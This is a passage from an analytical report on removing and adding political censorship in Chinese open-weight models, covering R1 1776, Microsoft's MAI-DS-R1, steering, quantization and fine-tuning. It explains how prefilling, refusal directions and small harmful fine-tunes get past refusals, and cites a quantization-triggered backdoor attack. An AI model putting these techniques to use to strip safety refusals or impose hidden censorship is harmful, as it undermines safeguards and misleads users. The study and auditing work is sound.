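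Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, has shown 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a single month, along with 11 models fine-tuned from it and 12 quantized versions. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shows about 405,500 downloads.

Perplexity did not give all its later products the same treatment. In November 2026 the company Hirundo tested small "decision models", which decide what other AI systems may answer, search for or do. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that Perplexity's model, when scoring how much requests deserved restriction, rated those about China 16 points higher out of 100 than matching requests about other places. Leybovich blames the bias on Alibaba's Qwen, the model Perplexity built on. Hirundo has an interest in finding such bias because it offers a patch for it, but the result is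 plausible. Decensoring one model has no effect on the next one a company builds on a different Chinese base model.

### Searching for topics that nobody listed

A fixed list of questions can only reveal censorship that its writers expected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues built a crawler that gets a model to list its own forbidden topics, and used it on the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025).

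The crawler uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. It starts with a single generic phrase, "a sensitive topic", and prefills the reply or the reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)". The crawler keeps the first ten items the model lists, translates any Chinese into English, and discards items too similar in meaning to ones it already has.

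The model might have invented the items, so the crawler checks each one without a prefilled answer. It asks the model to write six requests for help on the subject, then sends them back to the model. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the item counts as forbidden and joins the pool of starting points for the next round. One forbidden subject tends to lead to related ones, much as a web crawler finds new pages by following links. At the end, a language model groups the items into topics.

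Rager and colleagues first tested their crawler on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have published the data they used to teach it what to refuse. The crawler found 30 of the 36 topics in that data, according to the breakdown in the paper (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model what it refuses found 28, with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese government that direct questioning had missed.

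They ran the crawler on two copies of R1 1776, one at full precision, with 16 bits per parameter, and one quantized to 8 bits per parameter to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision copy reasoned about the question and described the protests, but the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and gave R1's old refusal almost word for word.

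Some of the retraining survived in the 8-bit copy, which answered questions about protests and subversive content, two subjects that DeepSeek's own version refused to discuss. The crawler deliberately searches for refusals, so its results do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. It also counts only refusals, so it would have missed state-aligned answers in either copy.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's own API, so the problem had also reached customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been running a quantized version there, although it had evaluated the full-precision version during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the launch. Perplexity's own tests had missed the fault, which outside researchers found using a published method and downloadable weights.

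### How rounding can bring back censorship

Quantization rounds every parameter to the nearest of a limited set of values, at most 256 with 8 bits. Suppose the parameters in one part of a model run from −1.27 to 1.27, so the permitted values are 0.01 apart. If retraining moves a parameter from 0.402 to 0.404, both numbers round to 0.40 and the change disappears. If it moves another from 0.404 to 0.406, the rounded value goes from 0.40 to 0.41, a change five times as large as intended.

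When retraining moves each parameter by a small amount d and the permitted values are a distance s apart, only a fraction d/s of the parameters will cross a rounding boundary. In the example this is 0.002/0.01, or one in five. The other four in five round to the same values as they would have without retraining. Each parameter that crosses moves by s, so rounding preserves the average change, (d/s) × s = d, but makes the individual changes much noisier.

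The noise from quantization usually mostly cancels out, because each step of the computation adds up thousands of parameters, and quantized models generally behave much like the originals. The noise matters when a model is almost equally likely to do either of two things. If retraining made R1 1776 only slightly more likely to start reasoning than to skip it, a little noise could reverse that. The model would then likely return to its original refusal, if the retraining had outweighed the refusal without erasing it.

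This explanation fits the results, but Rager and colleagues did not test it. They cite Egashira and colleagues, who studied a deliberate attack in which someone trains a model to behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. That work shows that rounding can switch a behaviour on, but not that it did so in R1 1776, where nobody intended the effect.

The 70-billion-parameter model is also an imperfect stand-in for the full R1. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output before Perplexity retrained it. Llama refused none of the politically sensitive clusters in the crawl, so the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals must have come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. In the full R1, DeepSeek also controlled the pretraining, and the network has a different design and nearly ten times as many parameters. Rounding might restore either more censorship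 there or less. The fault in Perplexity's API suggests that the problem was not limited to one research setup, but Rager and colleagues do not give the size of the model behind the API.

The finding matters most to people who run models at home. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds, so home users nearly always choose a quantized copy. A decensored model that passes its maker's tests at full precision may still refuse to answer questions on their machines.

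### Microsoft adds safety training

Microsoft released its own retrained R1 in April 2025. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a training set more than ten times the size of Perplexity's. About 350,000 multilingual examples came from inside the company and covered topics on which people had reported bias. Another 110,000 came from the published safety data for Tulu 3 and teach a model which requests to decline.

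According to Microsoft's Azure cloud catalogue entry for *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer nearly all the questions it normally censors just by supplying the first words of its reasoning. Microsoft may have used a similar method to get uncensored answers from R1. If so, much of what the new model learned was to give, without special prompting, answers that R1 could already produce.

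Microsoft tested its model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, covering topics that R1 blocks. The model answered 99.3% of them (its description reads "blocked 99.3%", evidently a slip), and R1 1776 did equally well. This supports Perplexity's main result better than Perplexity's own test does, because Microsoft was promoting a competing model and would have gained from finding refusals by R1 1776. Microsoft's model scored higher than R1 1776 on "satisfaction", an internal measure of how well an answer addresses the question.

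On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, Microsoft's model produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1. This result bears on the objection that removing political refusals also removes safety refusals. Small models did lose many of their safety refusals when García-Ferrero and colleagues steered them away from political refusals. A developer who retrains a model can restore or strengthen those refusals by adding the right examples, but few people outside large companies can afford to retrain R1.

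Microsoft's model performed well but attracted few users. Its Hugging Face page has shown 284 downloads in a month, and according to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, no provider on that marketplace for AI model access has offered it since 12 December 2025. By then R1 was old, and newer Chinese models had been released with their own censorship.

### Removing parameters to remove censorship

Multiverse Computing, the company behind *Refusal Steering*, took a different approach with R1 Slim in November 2025. Its *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes a version of R1 with over 300 billion fewer parameters, made with the company's proprietary compression software. The software uses tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that replaces a large table of numbers with several smaller ones whose product is nearly the same. In the simplest case, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, which has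 16 million entries, is replaced by two tables of 4,000 by 500 and 500 by 4,000, which have 4 million in total. Their product can be close to the original table if most of its detail was redundant.

Multiverse writes that it also located and removed the weights that held the political restrictions, then trained the model further to repair the damage, a step it calls healing. It does not explain how it located those weights. Further training can change a model's answers by itself, so there is no way to tell which step ended the censorship without a copy that went through the healing but kept the supposed censorship weights.

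Multiverse reports "minimal accuracy loss" on six standard tests. As evidence that the censorship is gone, it shows example answers but doesn't report how often the model still gives censored ones. It also promises that its steps are "documented and reproducible for independent review", which is hard to reconcile with a proprietary method. The company sells access to the model through its own API and Amazon's cloud marketplace.

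Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) gives more detail about the side effects in two newer models. The altered GLM 5.1 fell from 42 to 38 on a test of command-line work but rose from 25.60 to 30.16 on a programming test. The altered Qwen lost about 3.5 points on following instructions and 2.5 on programming. GLM's higher programming score suggests that healing changes more than censorship, or that these scores vary by several points anyway. Multiverse concluded from an internal benchmark that both models now answer about as readily as Llama 3.3 and a model from the French company Mistral, and that they still refuse harmful requests.

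### Two edited Qwen models and an open one

In October 2026 two companies released altered versions of Alibaba's models within ten days of each other. Hirundo, which evaluates and repairs models for organisations that use them, applied "behavioural unlearning" to Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. Unlearning is extra training that aims to remove one behaviour while keeping the model's other abilities. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports a fall from 89.8% to 2.8% for another Qwen model that Hirundo treated earlier.

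Hirundo also found that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure programs for some customers. Apps for a US defence contractor were open to attack 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. After the unlearning, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment shows that the behaviour was in the weights, since Hirundo ran the model itself, but the cause is less certain. Luria takes the result as proof that the weakness came from the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and that removing the alignment fixed it. However, any extra training might have narrowed the gap, and Hirundo did not report retraining a copy on unrelated material for comparison. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* adds that Hirundo had chosen the task with the clearest gap from 11 tasks, and that one gap between the US contractor and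 a neutral customer remained in the altered model.

Interpretic AI's version of Qwen3.8-27B followed on 31 October. On the 113 sensitive questions in Pan and Xu's set, the number of censored answers fell from 98 to 4. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit", has released no paper or code, and warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either company's results.

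A few days later, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presented a retrained version of the same Qwen3.8-27B. Nous, which makes its own versions of open-weight models, retrained it with help from a "teacher" model called Inkling and published the weights, the training data and its 803-prompt test. Grok 4.7 judged the answers without being told which model had written them, and had to quote a phrase from an answer before labelling it propaganda.

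| Altered model | Method | Maker's own test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, February 2025 | Fine-tuning on 40,000 prompts | Over 1,000 examples | Censored: about 85% → 0% |
| MAI-DS-R1, April 2025 | Fine-tuning on about 460,000 examples | 3,300 prompts on blocked topics | Answered: 99.3% |
| R1 Slim, November 2025 | Compression, removal of weights, further training | Example answers | No rate given |
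| Qwen3-Coder (Hirundo), October 2026 | Unlearning | 500 questions | Censored or biased: 46.6% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic), October 2026 | Unspecified edit to the weights | 113 questions in Chinese | Censored: 86.7% → 3.5% |
| Arete-27B, November 2026 | Retraining with a teacher model | 803 prompts | Propaganda: 22% → 0.9% |

The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differed. Interpretic and Nous started from the same model, but Interpretic found 86.7% of its answers censored, while Nous found propaganda in 22%. Interpretic asked in Chinese about subjects that researchers had chosen for their sensitivity. Nous took its prompts from English-language sources and included milder subjects such as education and the environment. It counted an answer as propaganda only if it adopted the Chinese state's account, so a plain refusal would not count. The table does support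 the conclusion that several quite different methods can bring a censorship score close to zero on a test that the maker chose. Apart from Microsoft's test of R1 1776, the only outside check here is by Rager and colleagues, who found a serious fault.

### What these projects took from published research

All six projects depended on a Chinese company publishing its weights. They relied much less obviously on published research about how models refuse. Perplexity and Microsoft describe ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to find a refusal direction. Perplexity used Nvidia's training software, and the ideas it needed, such as including reasoning in the training examples, were already common in the field. Microsoft made more use of openly published work, taking almost a quarter of its examples from Tulu 3 and its safety test from HarmBench. Both came from safety research, and Microsoft used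 them to make a decensored model safer.

Multiverse drew on its own research. Multiverse Computing (2024) announced a paper on its compression method. Román Orús, the company's chief scientific officer, is an author of both that paper and *Refusal Steering*. The steering method works on a model as it runs, whereas R1 Slim has parts of its weights missing, so the company may have used related ideas or quite separate ones. Interpretic's "targeted weight edit" could be a form of abliteration, but the phrase would fit many other methods.

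Several of these companies used published tests and questions. Interpretic used Pan and Xu's questions, and Hirundo ran its security experiment on BaxBench, a benchmark partly from ETH Zurich. This lets outsiders compare results, at least roughly. But the companies have mostly benefited from published research without adding much to it. Perplexity, Hirundo and Interpretic released their altered models for free, which helps users, but a developer who wanted to repeat the work on next year's model would learn little from Interpretic's description and only the outline from Perplexity's. Nous's training data would be far more useful to them.

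### Whose views a retrained model takes on

Retraining lets whoever supplies the training examples decide what they say about Taiwan or Tibet, a risk that abliteration mostly avoids. Perplexity called its model "unbiased, accurate, and factual", yet named it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. DeepLearning.AI praised the work as an effort to make a model reflect its users' values, although Perplexity chose the answers to the users' questions.

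Perplexity's sample answer on Taiwan and Nvidia is some evidence of a slight slant. Most of it deals with supply chains, sanctions and the risk of war, but one item, headed "Western Perspective", says that people in democratic societies widely support Taiwan's right to self-determination. The heading at least makes clear whose view this is, which R1's original answer did not do. However, the answer has no matching item for Beijing's perspective.

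Later companies have been more open about their aims. Hirundo calls its process "Westernization", and Nous says it retrained Qwen "to reinforce Western values". Nous argues that the leading AI companies all give their models a similar worldview, and that open weights let other people build models with different ones. It does not claim that its own model is neutral, and its argument implies that a slant is acceptable as long as users have several to choose from. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that decensoring simply restores the truth.

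The tests cannot establish how large the slant is, because they measure bias in only one direction. Nous's propaganda score counts phrases that adopt the Chinese state's account, so a model that repeated the American government's account of every dispute would get a perfect score. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) explicitly uses a Western standard. It counts an answer as leaning towards China if, for example, the answer describes China's government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By that definition, a favourable answer about Chinese railways could count as leaning towards China even if it were entirely accurate.

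This does not make the retrained models as unreliable as the originals. Many of the censored questions have factual answers, and stating that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is not a Western opinion. Nous scored facts separately from framing, and its model's average rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. But Nous took all the required facts from English-language sources, so the score doesn't measure whether the model includes facts that those sources tend to leave out. A fairer test would also compare the model's answers before and after retraining on subjects that embarrass Western governments. Anyone can run this test on Arete-27B, then search Nous's published training data for the examples that caused any changes.

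## The case that the same research helps censors

Nous Research retrained a Chinese model to reinforce Western values. The same procedure could reinforce a government's values if it used different training examples. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* makes the same point about alignment techniques in general.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the strongest version of this argument in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*. They argue that the search for a perfectly aligned model also gives governments and AI companies an ever better tool for controlling information. Even flawless research would have this problem, because a method that makes a model follow its trainer's intentions works for any trainer. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot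 see or challenge the decision.

They also argue that this is already happening. Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter their training data, and China's internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their main example outside China is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. After Musk promised to "fix" some answers he disagreed with, Grok's political answers shifted, apparently because someone had changed its system prompt.

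Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They call for benchmarks that measure censorship, more disclosure by AI companies, more competition, and franker discussion of misuse in research papers. *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests considering whether to keep some safety research private. Many people in AI already see strategic reasons to do this with some research on making models more powerful.

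These arguments are about alignment research in general. The narrower case against publishing research on removing refusals is that the methods also work in reverse and that publishing them shows censors what to fix.

### Adding refusals

In the earlier two-number example, removing the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8) turned the activation (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with r is 0. Adding 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), gives (2.64, 0.52), whose dot product with r is 2. Removal turned the second request's activation into (−1.6, 1.2). Adding 2r to that gives (−0.4, 2.8), whose dot product with r is also 2.

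Before steering, the two dot products were 2.6 and 1. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever its dot product is above 1.5. It would originally have refused the first request and answered the second, but now it refuses both, whatever they are about.

Cyberey and Evans's method has a single setting that runs from −1, which suppresses refusals, to 1, which adds them. They write that it can "either weaken or strengthen censorship". With the setting at 1, six of their eight models refused harmless instructions with an average probability of at least 0.93, compared with 0.03 or less before steering. For the other two, 01.AI's Yi and Llama 2, the average probabilities were 0.69 and 0.47. Cyberey and Evans imagine a company steering its model towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers. A company could presumably vary refusals by country in the same way.

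Few people would use a model that refused nearly everything, so a censor needs something more selective. García-Ferrero and colleagues came closer to this by reversing the sign of their best direction for removing political refusals from the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested the reversed direction on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing, and on 100 general prompts.

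Refusals of the political questions rose from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on the general prompts. A stronger push raised them to 72%, with a modest increase in refusals of the general prompts. When the researchers pushed towards 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts as well. The sensitive prompts used to find the direction were about Chinese politics, but refusals also rose on questions about other countries' politics, which suggests that a censor elsewhere might be able to use a similar direction.

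The 72% figure is unimpressive as censorship. DeepSeek's ordinary training made R1 censor every test question on many subjects, and R1 remained useful for other subjects. García-Ferrero and colleagues also say that choosing suitable training prompts could make a model change the subject or leave things out instead of refusing. That would suit a censor better, but they report no separate test of it.

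Safety researchers have already used the reversed method. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes adding the refusal direction as a promising way to make models reject malicious prompts, credits the idea partly to Arditi and colleagues, and tries to do it without affecting harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had published the direction as evidence of how easily someone could disable a model's refusals, and within about a year other researchers were using it to strengthen refusals.

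### Choosing which subjects to refuse

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a reliable version of their reversed method would need a way to switch steering on for some prompts only. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, had already built one. It uses a refusal direction, v, and a second direction, c, which represents a subject. They compute c by comparing prompts on that subject with other prompts. As the model reads a request, the method checks how closely the activation h lines up with c, and it adds the refusal direction only if the match is close enough:

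h' = h + f(s) · α · v

Here s is the cosine similarity between h and the part of h along c. The function f(s) is 1 if s is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose c = (0, 1), the threshold is 0.6, and αv is still 2r. For the request (−1, 2), the part along c is (0, 2), and s = 2/√5, or about 0.89. This is above the threshold, so the method adds 2r and the model becomes more likely to refuse. For the request (3, 1), s = 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is below the threshold, so the method doesn't change the activation.

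Lee and colleagues computed a condition for harmful requests in general, then tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute it.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to refuse in ordinary training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. On this test, steering made weakly trained models at least as selective as a model with full safety training.

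The researchers then computed separate conditions for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes. They could combine these into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison with the threshold let them make a model answer questions on one subject and refuse the rest. None of this required retraining. They released their code and say most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat. Replacing legal opinions with Tibet or labour protests would turn the method into a tool for political censorship.

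It is uncertain how well such a tool would work, because none of the five subjects was political. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others, so hate speech gave better results than legal opinions. Political censorship often depends on finer distinctions, such as between Tiananmen Square as a tourist attraction and as the site of a massacre. Censors already get such cases wrong, as when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Great Wall.

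Conditional steering could also help people evade censorship. Lee and colleagues removed refusals for chosen kinds of request by subtracting the refusal direction instead of adding it. In principle, someone could remove refusals only for political questions and leave the model's safety refusals in place. This might solve the problem García-Ferrero and colleagues had with small models, which lost many safety refusals along with the political ones. However, Lee and colleagues did not test this on political refusals, and they found that removing some refusals while adding others could make the added ones less effective.

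### What a censor already has

Ball and Hackemann compare methods of control by what each requires. Filtering pretraining data requires control of the whole training process and enormous computing power, but it changes the model most deeply. Post-training requires the model's weights and less computing power, and its effects persist. Controls on a running model, such as system prompts and filters, require few resources and are easy to change, but their effects are superficial.

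A company that builds its own model can use all of these methods, but an outsider with a downloaded model can't redo the pretraining and usually can't afford much post-training. Steering and abliteration may be the outsider's only practical options. Both use the same arithmetic to add censorship as to remove it, but they are far more useful to someone who has no better method.

Developers also need few examples to train a model to censor, as the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues showed. García-Ferrero and colleagues computed their best direction from about 1,500 sensitive prompts. Chinese companies must reportedly prepare far more for the regulator, including 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as prompts that the model must refuse.

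DeepSeek's open weights, which Perplexity used to remove censorship, also helped Huawei add it. Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Huawei and Zhejiang University used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips to train a modified version of R1. Huawei said this model was "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, describes the method as a post-training framework and gives a much lower success rate, just over 40%, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions.

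Companies that run a hosted service can also block a question before the model sees it, so they have little need to adjust the model's activations. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with prompts built from 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of the 200 prompts sent to its Kimi K3 model at the API, returning a content filter error.

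*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) suggests that developers build in most of the political control during development and post-training. Chinese models followed the rules more closely than foreign ones on everything the benchmark measured. The gap was widest on socialist values and China's constitution, and smaller on commercial matters. These results fit the explanation, but it is hard to confirm from the models' answers alone.

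Censors do use published alignment research of other kinds. *CHILLGuard* (2026) presents a model for filtering Chinese text, trained with a variant of direct preference optimization, a widely used method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Its categories of forbidden content include discrimination, terrorism and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The same filter can therefore block both terrorist content and political dissent, which is the dual use that Ball and Hackemann warn about. But the training method comes from mainstream work, so withholding research on refusal directions would not have prevented the filter.

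Steering would be more useful to a censor who runs a model that someone else trained. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of government efforts to influence AI models or develop their own in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. An official or a telecoms company in a small country could download a foreign model and add conditional steering without paying for retraining. The model would refuse in its own words, so users might not notice the interference, whereas Moonshot's error message shows them that an answer was blocked. A system prompt would be simpler, but steering kept a model to one subject better than a prompt did in most of the categories that Lee and colleagues compared. Published research could give such a censor a real advantage, but so far this is hypothetical.

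### What publication tells the developer

The second argument applies to audits as well as removal methods. When Rager and colleagues showed that a quantized R1 1776 had gone back to refusing political questions, Perplexity fixed its service. A company that wanted more censorship could likewise use an audit to find the subjects its model still discusses. Naseh and colleagues published the exact words that got R1 to answer almost every question it normally censored, so DeepSeek could train its next model to refuse after those words too.

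Rager and colleagues admit that publishing a method for auditing models lets developers train against it. They decided that public awareness mattered more, particularly because other researchers had already published the prefilling technique. That second reason is sound for prefilling, but it does not apply to the crawler, which was their own contribution. Developers could run the crawler on an unfinished model just as easily as auditors could after its release.

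DeepSeek can fix its hosted service, but it can't alter copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, so the published method keeps working on those. Developers may also know about a weakness before outsiders do. DeepSeek had noted that R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning and published a way to prevent this, so keeping the audit secret would mostly have kept users uninformed.

Public tests could also encourage developers to censor in ways the tests don't measure. Ball and Hackemann want standard benchmarks for censorship, but a benchmark that counts refusals gives developers a reason to replace them with misleading answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar change across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can read images. Newer models explicitly refused less often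 and more often gave answers that advanced the government's account.

The study ran 21,708 trials across nine models. Two language models judged every answer, and their labels matched the majority view of three human experts in 89.2% of 200 sampled cases. The researchers scored refusal and framing separately, so they could detect a model that had stopped refusing but still repeated the government's position. The comparison between generations is less reliable because the models grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters and the newest has a different design.

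The study also does not show why the change happened. Alibaba may have learned from published audits that refusals attract attention, or it may have reduced refusals because customers dislike them. Newer models may also just be better at writing persuasive answers. The result fits the view that censors adapt to criticism, but Yang and colleagues do not connect the change to any published research on removing censorship.

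### The closest documented case

The clearest example of Chinese researchers using such findings for political control comes from Minzu University of China in Beijing. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to make models consistent with Chinese values on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They started with a Chinese-language version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on about 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites, policies and books. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, some taken directly from foreign ministry spokespeople's remarks.

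In the last stage, Gao and colleagues deliberately weakened a model's safety training, citing earlier work showing that fine-tuning can do this. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad answers from a public safety dataset so that it would write provocative questions about subjects such as Taiwan. A larger Qwen model answered the questions in line with the desired values, and a third model discarded answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 training examples.

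A language model scored each answer, giving 5 points if it was fully in line with mainstream Chinese values and told from China's perspective, 3 if it was neutral, 1 if it openly contradicted the government, and 0 if it did not address the question. A refusal therefore scored lower than open contradiction. The aim was to produce state-aligned answers, and a refusal direction would have done little to help with that.

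| Model | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| Gao and colleagues' model, without the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| Gao and colleagues' model, complete | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the last stage added | 4.86 | 4.87 |

The last stage had a large effect, especially in English, but the deliberately weakened model may have contributed little to it. The comparison does not separate that model's effect from the effect of adding 64,238 examples, and the larger Qwen model wrote the answers. The researchers could also have collected provocative questions from people or from a less restricted model. In this case, the published finding about weakening safety training was convenient but probably not necessary.

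This was also a university project, and it used fine-tuning throughout. No Chinese company or government agency is known to have used refusal directions, abliteration or a published decensoring method to strengthen political censorship. That proves little by itself, because a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. But Huawei advertised its political filtering, and Gao and colleagues released their training data. People this open about censoring models would probably have mentioned steering if it had become important to their work.

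## The case that publication changes little

Hobbyists were making "uncensored" models before researchers explained how refusal works, and governments were already controlling AI services by other means. If Chinese censors have been able to censor models without using refusal directions, the people evading them might have been able to remove the censorship without them too. On this view, both sides would be in about the same position if nobody had published the research.

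Arditi and colleagues came close to this position when they defended their own paper. They wrote that people already knew how to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and that their method only "marginally lowers the bar". They were thinking of people who want harmful content, but if the paper gave those people little that was new, it's hard to see how it gave dissidents much more.

### Uncensored models before 2024

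The best-known early uncensored models came from Eric Hartford, a developer who released several in 2023. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains that many open chat models learned to refuse requests by imitating refusals in the ChatGPT answers they were trained on.

Hartford deleted the refusals from the training examples, along with as many biased answers as he could find. He then retrained the original pretrained model on the remaining examples, using the same method as before. For the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM, this took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. To filter the examples, he rewrote a script that others had used on another model, Vicuna. None of this required knowing what happens inside a model when it refuses.

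He complained mainly about American values, not state censorship. He argued that a model running on his own computer should answer his questions, and that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". Nous Research later defended Arete-27B in similar terms.

Refusals are fairly easy to find in a set of examples because they use stock phrases, but biased answers are harder to spot. One reader of Hartford's post asked whether he would just be replacing one bias with his own. On the page for a later model, *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, Hartford concedes that no model is "truly uncensored", because the pretrained model already has a moral outlook.

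The method also needs the original training examples, which a company that censors its model is unlikely to publish. Hartford and the company Abacus.AI avoided this by starting from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen1.5 and using other people's examples. Hartford's *Liberated-Qwen1.5-72B* describes a mixture of public datasets and 6,000 artificial conversations, with no guardrails added. Training took three days on eight H100 chips. Featherless' *Liberated-Qwen1.5-7B* (2024) dates a smaller version to 13 March 2024, about three months before Leonard Lin released deccp.

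Starting from the pretrained model discards all of Alibaba's post-training, including the parts that improve conversation. On a conversation test scored out of 10, an intermediate version of the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 8.05, compared with 8.34 for Alibaba's chat model. The intermediate version did as well on the first question but worse on the follow-up, where it scored 7.65 compared with 8.24.

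Hartford's Dolphin series did the same for Qwen2, the model that Lin abliterated. *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B* describes filtering the training data "to remove alignment and bias". In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Lin judged that the Dolphin versions had little or none of the Chinese political training, but gave no refusal rate for them. On his mixed benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Dolphin scored 0.4115, slightly below both the original model and his abliterated version.

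This is good evidence for the view that publication changes little. Lin's abliterated model still repeated the official line on Xinjiang, so the older method may have produced a less censored model than the new one, though with some loss of quality. The older method still depended on other kinds of openness, since Hartford needed Alibaba's weights, public datasets and free training software.

### Weakening refusals by accident

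In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that people could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows how many answers received the worst score.

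| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate attempts to undo safety training had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five updates to its weights.

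Later work has shown that the accidental effect depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight newer models on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions usually had this effect, but training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually didn't. The one exception was OLMo 2, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

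*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a small Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that kept their refusals in the later study. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time or with different settings. Cao and colleagues found that even repeating the same training with a different random seed could change compliance by up to 26 points.

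Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models. But just before the answer began, the median separation in the models with weakened refusals was only 38% of its original size.

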